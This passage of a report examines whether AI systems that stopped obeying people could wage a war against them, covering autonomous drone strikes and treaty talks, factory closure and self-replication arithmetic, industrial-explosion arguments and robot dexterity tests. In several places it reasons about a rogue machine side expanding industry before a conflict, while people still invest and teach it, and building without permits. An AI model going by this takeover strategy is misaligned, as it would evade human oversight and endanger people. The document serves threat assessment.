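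Applying the UN chair's distinction requires knowing the crew's instructions. People chose the target if the crew picked out this station's tanks, but software chose it if the crew told the drones to find propane tanks somewhere in the area. However, the chair also recorded that classification depends on a system's capability, so the drone would probably qualify as an autonomous weapon either way.

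Nobody seems to have intended the three deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the operators selected a category of target rather than a specific victim, and thinks this makes it hard to hold anyone criminally responsible. Others argue that existing law already makes commanders responsible for the weapons they deploy. Either way, the drone was carrying out its operators' purpose badly and had no goal of its own.

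Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July that Ukraine had done something similar, striking Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He did not say when the strike took place, and he added that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. The claim comes from one side in the war and, unlike the Zaporizhzhia account, is not supported by wreckage.

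### How common AI guidance is

Russia and Ukraine have deployed millions of drones since 2022. McAuliffe writes that there is no reliable estimate of how many have autonomous functions, and that reports suggest a small percentage. But the Hindustan Times describes terminal guidance as routine on both sides. Both could be right, since 1 per cent of two million drones would be 20,000.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The claim is hard to interpret without a starting number. Ukrainian troops logged about 200,000 drone strikes in total in June. If AI-guided strikes had risen from 100 a month to 1,000, they would make up 0.5 per cent of that total, but if they had risen from 2,000 to 20,000, they would make up 10 per cent. The ministry also says that a person decides whether to use the technology,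 so the figure probably refers mostly to terminal guidance. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

The growth is plausible because guidance modules could lower the cost of each hit. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm that sells one, says it raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone. Suppose one drone in five hits its target without the module. At the low end of the firm's claim, two in five would hit with it, so an army would need 2.5 drones per hit instead of 5. Even if each drone cost 20 per cent more, the cost per hit would fall by 40 per cent. These are the seller's figures, but the module would pay for itself even if the real improvement were much smaller.

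Large militaries are also building far more expensive machines. The US Air Force wants more than 150 uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters by the end of the decade, at a target price of about $30 million each. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave one of these jets high-level tactical instructions in flight, and the jet's software carried them out. The Air Force describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the same month (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

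Drones kill on a large scale elsewhere too, but it is often unclear how much their software did. In the first half of 2026, drones caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. Some of these drones were semi-autonomous, but the percentage also includes drones under full remote control, so it does not measure autonomous killing. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists say drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts, but notes that they have not been widely rolled out.

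### What makes machines choose badly

Target-recognition software sometimes misses real targets and sometimes picks out things that are not targets. How often a chosen target is wrong depends heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. In a district with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, it would pick out 9 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so more than two-thirds of its targets would be wrong. On a stretch of front with 990 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, the same software would pick out about 890 military vehicles and probably no civilian ones.

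This is one reason why a good score on a test range may be a poor guide to how a weapon will perform in a city. It also helps to explain why the ICRC, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asks states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back on its normal route by the afternoon, but a tank remains a military object. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

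Machines fighting without regard for the law would have less reason to avoid such errors. They would still lose a drone each time they attacked the wrong object, and would have to replace it.

Weather makes recognition harder. Cameras work poorly in fog, heavy rain and smoke. Thermal cameras help at night but give less detail, and software trained on pictures of summer fields may do worse in snow. Flight time is also limited. A small battery-powered drone can usually fly for minutes rather than hours, and searching for a target reduces how far it can travel. Larger aircraft can search for longer, but they cost more and are easier to detect and shoot down.

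People can also deceive the software. Armies have long used dummy tanks and camouflage against human observers, and software that relies on a narrow set of visual features may be easier to fool. Copies of a program share its weaknesses, so a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool the rest until somebody updates them. The unencrypted computers at Zaporizhzhia gave Ukraine an advantage of this kind, because people who know which objects a drone has learned to attack can hide them.

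Jamming the control link has no effect on a drone that operates without one. Jamming may still disrupt the drone's satellite navigation, although a drone that compares its camera view with stored images of the terrain can navigate without satellites. The remaining defences are physical, such as guns, nets over roads and interceptor drones, and they work the same way whether a person or the drone chose the target.

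Radio silence also has disadvantages for the attacker. A drone that neither sends nor receives cannot be called back, report what it hit or signal to the next drone that the target has already gone. It cannot easily take part in a swarm or a cognitive network either. Under heavy jamming, a machine force could often use weapons that are hard to stop or weapons that work together, but not both. Other kinds of link partly solve this problem. Russia has used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. But a cable ties a drone to its launch point, and an enemy can still jam or detect radio relays.

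### What governments have agreed

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though existing humanitarian law applies to them. Governments have discussed new rules in Geneva for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted by consensus a report that sets out what such weapons are and what limits should apply. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions, but it still wanted a treaty based on the text.

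The seventh review conference of the CCW opened on 16 November 2026. On 21 November, its 128 member states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, but not that it would be legally binding. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group can recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

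Every CCW decision requires consensus, which in practice gives each member a veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was weakened during the last night. At around two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected both to "negotiate" and to specifying what the instrument would include. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts also describe Russia's resistance as the main obstacle.

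More than 100 states wanted new law, but the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Reports disagree about the positions of some other states. Stanciuc, citing Politico, says Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among those that resisted binding rules, and that France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, says France and Germany were among the opponents of a binding treaty.

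Russia had set out its case at a preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, its delegate argued that existing law already covers weapons that use AI, that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The last point has some merit, since a more accurate weapon may hit fewer bystanders. But the weapon must be accurate in the place where an army uses it, and the Zaporizhzhia drone hit an apartment building.

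A ban would also be hard to verify. If a treaty allowed terminal guidance but prohibited autonomous target selection, inspectors would have to examine a drone's software, which they might obtain only from wreckage after an attack. The main international export-control agreements do not cover autonomy software for small drones.

Some of the proposed rules address the risk that people lose control of armed machines. Under the December 2025 draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in good time or that it can disable itself, and should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. Such rules could make runaway weapons less likely if governments followed them, but they would not restrain an AI system that had already taken control of the weapons.

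### What people still do for an autonomous weapon

Terminal guidance is available now, since two armies use it routinely. Automatic guns that shoot down missiles have been available for much longer. Autonomous selection from the wider range of targets in a land war counts as demonstrated in part. Russia may already use the V2U regularly enough to justify a higher rating for a narrow task, such as attacking one type of object in an area its crew has chosen. Public evidence does not show that any weapon can search a varied battlefield and reliably tell which objects are worth attacking.

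Even a weapon that could do this would do only a small part of the work of fighting. Before the strike on Zaporizhzhia, people had decided that a petrol station was worth attacking, trained the software, loaded the terrain images, armed the drones and launched them. Militaries may gradually stop requiring a person to approve targets, because jamming and speed both make approval harder. People would still have to do the work before launch, and the weapon would still have no aim beyond attacking the kind of target it had learned to recognise.

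A drone that explodes on impact needs no repairs, but it can attack only once, so an army that uses such drones needs a constant supply of new ones. Machines fighting a war against people with these drones would need the same. Larger machines that return from a mission need ground crews to refuel, rearm and repair them.

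## Automated manufacturing: whether machines could replace their losses

Machines already do much of the work in modern factories, but even a highly automated factory can depend on people at many points.

On an automated production line, machines do the repetitive work, such as placing components on a circuit board, while people load the line, watch it and repair it. A "lights-out" factory runs for hours or weeks with no workers on site, but it still needs parts from other companies and technicians who come in when something breaks. A self-reproducing production system would make more of itself, including the robots, the machine tools that build the robots, and the parts for both. Nobody has built one, but machines fighting a long war would need something close to it.

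### Machines that build machines

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. Such a machine seems to need a complete plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by giving the machine a constructor, a copier, a controller and a set of instructions describing those three devices. The constructor follows the instructions to build a second constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the instructions without interpreting them, so they don't have to describe themselves, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in much the same way.

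This solved the logical problem but not the industrial one. In one version, von Neumann imagined his machine surrounded by ready-made parts that it only had to find and join together, whereas a real factory has to make or obtain its parts.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA study held in the summer of 1980, outlines a design for a factory that could copy itself. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would land on the Moon, dig up and refine the soil, and build a copy of itself in about a year. The study team used "closure" to mean a factory's ability to meet its own needs for matter, energy and information. Production closure is the share of the inputs needed to build and maintain a system that the system itself produces. Complete closure is hard to reach because a few parts, above all computer chips, need a large industry of their own. Engineers call the parts that a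 self-copying machine has to import "vitamins".

The best-known attempt on Earth to build a machine that can copy itself is RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. An early model could print about half of its own parts, not counting screws and other fasteners. People had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, expects a machine industry in space to become self-sufficient in stages, at first importing precision parts and specialised tools from Earth, then gradually making more of them itself. He argues that AI systems would have good reason to cooperate with people during the early stages, since a conflict would cut off the imports.

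### The arithmetic of closure

Suppose a factory makes a share *c* of what goes into each robot, and has a stock of outside parts worth *S* whole robots. Each new robot uses up 1 − *c* of a robot's worth of that stock, so:

robots built = S ÷ (1 − c)

If a factory's stock of outside parts is worth 1,000 robots and closure is 95 per cent, each new robot uses outside parts worth 0.05 of a robot, so the factory can build 20,000. Output then stops, even if the factory still has plenty of everything it makes for itself.

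| Production closure | Robots built from outside parts worth 1,000 robots |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 20,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 |
| 100% | No limit from outside parts |

The last few percentage points of closure matter most. Raising closure from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies output by five, as much as raising it from 50 to 90 per cent.

How long a stock of parts for 20,000 replacement robots would last depends on the rate of loss. A force losing 1,000 robots a day would use them up in 20 days. If a force of 10,000 robots was not fighting and each robot lasted five years, it would need 2,000 replacements a year, and the stock would last ten years.

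Growth is more demanding than replacement. Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million, a thousandfold increase, would take about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. At 95 per cent closure, the additional robots would also need outside parts equivalent to about 500,000 robots, so the outside suppliers would have to grow almost as fast as the factory.

A single percentage can overstate how self-sufficient a factory is, because it treats all inputs as interchangeable. If a chip accounts for 1 per cent of a robot's cost and the factory can't get one, it can't finish any robots. The factory's own equipment also wears out. A plant that made every part of a robot but none of its cutting tools would have to stop when the tools became blunt.

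### What factories do without people today

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a press release from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year. ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) gives the federation's figures for the largest markets.

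| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 59% |
| United States | 38,400 | about 6% |
| Japan | 36,200 | about 6% |
| South Korea | 30,200 | about 5% |
| Germany | 24,800 | about 4% |

Chinese companies also supplied 55 per cent of the robots that Chinese factories installed, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). China therefore has higher closure in robots than a country that imports nearly all of them, although its robot makers may still depend on some foreign components.

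Factory workers still greatly outnumber robots. The federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* reports 452 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in Japan, 323 in the United States and 193 in China. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement at a fixed station, so these figures don't show how long the machinery could run unattended.

FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has the most famous lights-out plant. Its robots have been building other robots near Mount Fuji since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. The company still employs thousands of people, who design the robots, program and repair the production machines, and buy materials and electronics. In 2024 the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing that it says can run around the clock without production workers and make 10 million phones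 a year. Engineers maintain the production lines, and the factory assembles the phones from chips, screens and batteries made by other companies. Both plants use little labour on the factory floor, but neither is close to full production closure.

Automated factories work best when they make one design in very large numbers for a long time. Each design change requires new tools and programs, followed by a period of faults that people fix. But makers of the drones used in Ukraine change their designs within weeks as the enemy adapts. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked in AI at Google and in military production at Airbus, points out in RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* that car plants are tooled for model cycles lasting several years. Machines fighting a war would have to redesign their weapons and production lines together. AI might do the design work quickly, but the machines would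 still need a way to rebuild the lines.

### How Ukraine and Russia make drones

Ukraine built about 4 million drones and other robotic systems in 2025, by Urbanski's count, mostly by hand. Hundreds of companies, some of them little more than workshops, employ people to solder wires, fit motors, load software and test each drone. Machines place the components on many of the circuit boards, and 3D printers make brackets and casings. A great advantage of manual assembly is that a manager can explain a new design to a worker in an afternoon.

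Russia makes its larger long-range attack drones in a more centralised way, notably at a big plant in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan. The plant uses more industrial equipment, but journalists have found that it also recruited students from a local technical college and young women from African countries to do assembly work. It would not have needed to recruit so widely if it had automated this work.

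Money and advanced technology do not guarantee fast production. By mid-2026, suppliers had delivered fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems that the Pentagon had ordered under its drone initiative, according to RUSI. The two countries best at making cheap drones in quantity still rely heavily on manual labour. The reason may be low wages and constant design changes more than any technical barrier, and drone makers could probably automate much more if labour became scarce.

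### What goes into one drone

Even a fully automated assembly plant would be only the last stage of a long supply chain. Russia's V2U drone, for example, runs its AI software on an Nvidia Jetson Orin chip, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace.

**Chips.** Nvidia designs its chips in California, and contract manufacturers in East Asia produce them. Chip factories are among the most automated workplaces in the world, with overhead vehicles carrying silicon wafers between machines, but they also employ many engineers to track down defects. The most advanced chips, including those in AI data centres, require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and it depends on specialised suppliers such as the German optics company Zeiss. Drones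 can use older chips, which more factories can make, but the AI running the war would probably need more advanced ones.

**Magnets.** Every electric motor in the drone contains permanent magnets, and China makes 90 to 98 per cent of them, according to RUSI. The strongest ones use rare-earth metals, which chemical plants separate from ores in many steps. China has been tightening export controls on rare earths since 2025. Urbanski writes that stalled magnet shipments nearly idled production lines at German car-parts makers and halted production of Tesla's Optimus robot. A factory can use weaker magnets, but the motors are then heavier for the same power, which shortens a drone's range.

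China makes most of the world's lithium-ion battery cells and refines most of the graphite used in them. Some also contain nickel, and Indonesia produces about 60 per cent of the world's supply. Cell factories are highly automated, but new ones often take years to reduce their defect rates.

**Mining.** Iron and aluminium are so abundant that energy is the main limit on their supply. Copper is harder to obtain because the ore that companies mine now averages about 0.5 per cent copper, down from about 2 per cent in 1900. Driverless lorries already haul ore at some large mines, but people supervise them remotely and repair them on site.

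All of these plants need a steady supply of electricity. Solar panels can run for years with little attention, but they need batteries or a grid to supply a factory at night. Large power transformers are a weak point in the grid because skilled workers build many of them to order, and a customer may wait years for one.

The supply chain's tightest bottlenecks are chip-making equipment, which only a few companies know how to build, and magnets, nearly all of which are made in China. This concentration would not necessarily protect people. If machines controlled China's factories, they would have most of the world's magnets and batteries, and people elsewhere would be short of both. The machines would still need chip-making equipment from several countries.

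### The argument for an industrial explosion

If machines could supply all their own inputs, production might grow very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this possibility an industrial explosion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, continue with robot factories that run by themselves, and end with microscopic machines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses government statistics to support the second stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The argument assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves, and it depends on six premises.

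1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the mental work that people do.
2. The same AI can control robots well enough to do nearly all skilled physical work.
3. The robots and their computers cost much less than the workers they replace.
4. Factories, mines and power stations can then build more of one another without waiting for workers.
5. Their owners reinvest much of the output instead of consuming it.
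6. Permits, energy and raw materials do not stop the growth until it has gone through many doublings.

MacAskill and Moorhouse infer the first premise from trends in AI. Binder assumes it to explore what would follow, and adds that current systems are not close to making it true. He supports the second premise with the long history of remote control. Human operators have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, which shows that hardware can do skilled work when something competent controls it. But remote control has been proven in only a limited range of tasks, and a self-sufficient industry would need robots for almost every task.

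The cost premise is more secure. Binder imagines a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces workers who earn $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. At a quarter of a person's speed, it would take 24 weeks, which is still an excellent investment. The machine side would need to economize on metal, chips and electricity rather than make a profit, but a low price is a fair sign that a robot uses little of them.

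The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A company that buys a second set of machines today also needs a second set of workers, which it cannot manufacture. If robots are the workers, each round of production can add workers for the next. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production fully enough for machines to replicate themselves would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research.

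Binder points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. He calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months instead of roughly every year. The machine side should benefit from not having to feed or house a population, but it would have to build weapons. In Binder's model, a drone lost in battle would count as consumption because it adds nothing to later production.

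### Whether a few bottlenecks would stop the growth

Many economists doubt that growth could accelerate so sharply. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" limit growth. When a product needs many tasks, even a huge improvement in some of them adds little output if the others stay slow. If robots build a car's body in a minute and a person needs an hour to wire it, making the body in a second will hardly increase the number of cars.

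*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this reasoning to physical work. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often hard for machines. In the paper's model, people remain necessary if there is at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing power can automate. The model does not establish that any such task exists. People do every industrial task with ordinary bodies and brains, so it would be surprising if one were permanently impossible for machines. It is more plausible that some tasks will stay very expensive to automate for decades.

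Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would limit production less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers replaced by robots elsewhere could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The arithmetic is the same as for 95 per cent closure, with human labour in place of outside parts.

Having people do the jobs that machines can't works well in a peaceful economy. In a war between machines and people, most of those workers would presumably refuse. If one essential task in 20 still needed a person, production could then stop altogether. Fast industrial expansion is therefore much easier to imagine before such a war, while people still invest in the factories and do the remaining jobs, than during it. That expansion would also leave the machine side far stronger if the AI systems running the factories later stopped obeying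 people.

Chips are the most disputed bottleneck. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which sets out Binder's full calculation, one reader argued that chip-making might hold everything back because it is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are only a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, so it could spend more on them to make up for long delays. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail. His answer shows that the economy could afford the chips, but not that more spending could quickly produce another ASML. Another commenter suggested that older types of chip might be quite easy to produce in much larger numbers even if the newest ones were not.

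### Permits, energy and materials

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that permits could slow construction. New power stations and high-technology factories take about one to three years to build even without permit delays, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. They argue that the economic and military disadvantages of waiting would become too great, and that any country that waived its rules would soon have most of the world's industry. Binder makes a similar point about neighbouring American states. This is a reasonable prediction about competition between governments, but it assumes that they would not agree on limits or enforce them. An AI system that had stopped obeying people would presumably build without permits, although people might well notice the construction.

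Energy would limit how fast automated industry grows more than how large it eventually becomes. Power stations need a lot of equipment for their output, and every other industry needs more power to expand. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which starts from today's American economy instead of an ideal one, machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity and other utilities take years. Binder also expects an economy that gave up fossil fuels to double about every two years at present costs, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants take more equipment to build.

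Sunlight would allow a great deal of growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people could use 100 times as much energy as now by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans, but copper might run short first. They calculate that the solar panels would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times all the known and estimated deposits, and suggest refining the rest from rock with much lower concentrations. That may be impractical. According to Binder's first part, copper at concentrations below about 0.1 per cent is locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Average rock contains about 0.006 per cent. The shortage would probably not prevent growth, because aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. The machine side could also fight a war with a tiny fraction of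 the energy in MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Experienced workers know many things that no manual contains, which philosophers and economists call tacit knowledge. A machinist may hear that a cutting tool is about to break, and a chip engineer may remember which combination of small changes fixed a similar fault years ago. Tacit knowledge is a large part of why companies that buy the right machines and hire good engineers can still spend years learning to use the machines well.

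Binder's input-output tables record what about 400 American industries buy from one another, so his model includes the steel and electricity a machine-tool factory uses, but not what its staff know. He assumes that AI able to do every human job would already have that knowledge or could acquire it.

AI would have some advantages in learning to run factories. It could read all of a factory's records, monitor thousands of sensors at once and share what one copy learned with every other copy. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, AI would manage human workers during the early build-out, which would let it record how they solved problems. But much of the learning would still have to come from making things, watching them fail and trying again. However quickly the AI thinks, a fault in a batch of chips may not show up until after several months of processing. This gives the machine side another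 reason to expand before a war, while skilled people are still willing to teach it.

### Estimates of doubling times

The published estimates depend heavily on what their authors assume.

| Source | What doubles | Main assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | Industrial robots in use | Growth continues at the 2025 rate of 9% | About 8 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Automated factories | A factory can copy itself in two years, and three-quarters of factories build more factories | About 2.5 years |
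| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Robots | A $100,000 robot does five times a worker's hours, and all profits buy more robots | About 6 months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* | A fully automated economy | Today's methods, some construction delays, no consumption | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* | Electricity and other utilities | Robots can replace all workers, starting from today's American economy | 4 to 5 years at first, then about half as long |

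The gap between eight years and one year shows how much the argument depends on full automation, since the eight-year figure describes an industry that still needs people everywhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention doubling times of days or weeks, citing fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week. This shows that such speeds are physically possible for something that reproduces, but flies eat ready-made food and do not have to manufacture chips.

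Binder's figures are the most careful of these because he checks each industry's needs against every other industry's output. He also ran the calculation for 18 wealthy countries and got similar results for most of them. The method calculates how fast a system with complete closure would grow once built, but it cannot test whether robots could run all the industries. It also treats the whole economy as intact, whereas a machine side at war might hold only some industries and find many of those damaged. The size of the smallest complete set of industries might matter more to that side than the top growth rate, but Binder does not estimate that size.

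### When AI hardware could run without people

Self-sufficiency means that AI systems can keep their hardware powered, repaired and replaced without human labour. It does not require growth, so it could come earlier than an industrial explosion. It also does not have to be complete at the start, because chips wear out over years, whereas a data centre without power or cooling fails within hours or days. If the machine side had a million AI chips and a tenth of those still working failed each year, it would have about 590,000 after five years without making any. It would need robots to run power stations almost immediately, but it might have years to learn to make chips.

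None of these authors gives a calendar date for self-sufficiency. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist. His model has robot production rising from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI. If the model and either of his dates were right, an industry that needed few workers could appear in the mid-2030s or the mid-2050s, or later if chip-making or tacit skill took longer to automate. Potapov expects an independent machine industry in space to take between several decades and a century, even with much better robots. Building one in space is harder than on Earth, where a factory can start with existing mines, roads and power lines.

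Only parts of the production process have been shown to work without people. Automated equipment welds, machines metal and assembles electronics with little supervision, and a few factories run unattended for days or weeks. Nobody has demonstrated a supply chain that runs from the mine to the finished robot without people, and no factory of any size has reproduced itself. AI agents can already do some of the work of designing products, planning production and ordering parts. Technicians still come into FANUC's plant for physical work, such as changing a worn tool, freeing a jammed part or finding a loose cable behind a cabinet.

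## General-purpose robots: whether machines could do the remaining physical work

The work that factories still leave to technicians is mostly irregular. A welding robot can make the same weld thousands of times because every car body reaches it in the same position, but nobody knows in advance which cable will come loose or what will be in the way when someone goes to fix it.

Machines fighting a war would need a lot of irregular physical work done. Guns and aircraft need loading, often with heavy ammunition. Vehicles need fuel, new tyres and sometimes towing when they get stuck. New factories need foundations, pipes and wiring. Power-station workers replace leaking seals and clogged filters, and line crews repair the grid after storms. Data-centre staff replace failed drives and fans and trace leaks in the cooling system. The machine side could delay some of these jobs for weeks, but not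 repairs to a data centre's cooling.

A general-purpose robot would do many such jobs with one body and one set of software. Vermeer and colleagues, who worry mainly about attackers hijacking robots, name two physical abilities that would make robots under AGI control dangerous. The first is mobility, or getting to the work, which may mean climbing stairs, opening doors or crossing rubble. The second is dexterous manipulation, or handling objects precisely and with the right force, as when a mechanic starts a screw by hand. To replace workers altogether, a robot would also need to be reliable enough to finish the job nearly every time without help.

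### How small errors add up

If a robot gets each step of a job right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time therefore completes a 20-step repair only about 36 per cent of the time.

| Success per step | 20-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | almost never |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
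| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

This is too pessimistic for a robot that notices its mistakes. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and it completes the 20-step repair 95 per cent of the time. Learning to recover from mistakes may therefore be easier than learning never to make them. But a second attempt doesn't help if the first stripped the head of a bolt or dropped a washer into a turbine.

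### How robots learn physical skills

A robotics foundation model is a large neural network that learns from many tasks, and often from many kinds of robot, so that engineers do not have to program each task separately. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by the American company Physical Intelligence. It starts as a model that can already interpret images and text, so it can recognise a teapot before it learns to move one. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work, many made while a person steered the robot remotely. Each recording contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, a written instruction and the movements that followed. The model learns from these to predict the next short burst of movement. In use, the robot carries out part of that burst and takes new images, and the model predicts again.

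The training data also include failed attempts, videos people filmed from their own point of view, and web material. Training on clumsy attempts would normally make a robot clumsier, so staff label recordings for quality and mistakes, and the company adds how long each took. The robot can then learn from bad examples while still aiming to work quickly and cleanly. When Ai and colleagues added worse recordings of laundry folding, the model trained with labels kept improving, while the model trained without them could get worse.

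Developers could train language models on text from the internet, but no comparable store of data exists for physical skills, and data on touch is the scarcest. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks points out that people have long had ways to record, transmit and replay sounds and images, but have none for touch. Brooks built robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for decades, and his companies have sold robots ranging from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms. He cites research that found about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. A video of someone tightening a nut shows how the fingers move, but not how hard they press or the slight slip that makes the person grip harder. People who operate robots remotely usually can't feel much of this either, so the recordings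 they make leave out most of it.

### Tests in unfamiliar places

A company can film a robot until it succeeds, so a video shows that the robot can do a task but not how often it succeeds. The best evidence comes from repeated tests in places or on tasks that were not part of the robot's training.

In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model, π0.5, in homes it had never seen. The model could tidy their kitchens and bedrooms, but the company called it "far from perfect". A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. Across 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill, π0.7 followed far more of the instructions correctly than its predecessors. That score counts instructions rather than finished jobs. A robot that followed 90 per cent of its instructions would complete a sequence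 of six only about 53 per cent of the time.

Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues reported success rates that were often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks and between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, π0.7 folded a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, although nobody had collected laundry data with those arms. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced operators who controlled the arms remotely and were also new to folding shirts with them. The operators would presumably have improved with practice, but the comparison suggests that clumsy hardware caused some of the robot's failures.

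Longer tasks were harder. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone just asked it to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train software that gives the instructions automatically. The software did about as well as the human coach on five tasks. If this approach extends to industrial work, an AI agent might supply the instructions, and the machine side would need fewer human helpers than the first experiment implies.

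The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions how new the air-fryer task was, because the training data included a different robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence considers those recordings quite different from what its robot did, but Ai and colleagues concede that they can't be certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. A robot that recombines old skills is still useful, but the doubt matters more for equipment unlike anything in its training, such as a high-voltage switch.

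These are a developer's tests of its own product. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a more independent method, in which evaluators in different places compare pairs of models on tasks and in settings that vary between evaluators. Its first results came from more than 600 comparisons of seven models. The method ranks models but does not establish whether even the best one is good enough to work unsupervised in a power station.

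The figure most often quoted against robots, a 12 per cent success rate on household tasks, seems to come from a simulation rather than from real homes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls these "real household tasks" and compares the figure with 89.4 per cent on RLBench, a simulated test. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the lower figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, which is also a simulation, and on which the top team fully completed 12.4 per cent of tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K's activities are long and have many steps, whereas RLBench mostly tests short tasks at a table, so the gap probably reflects task length and complexity more than any difference between the laboratory and the home.

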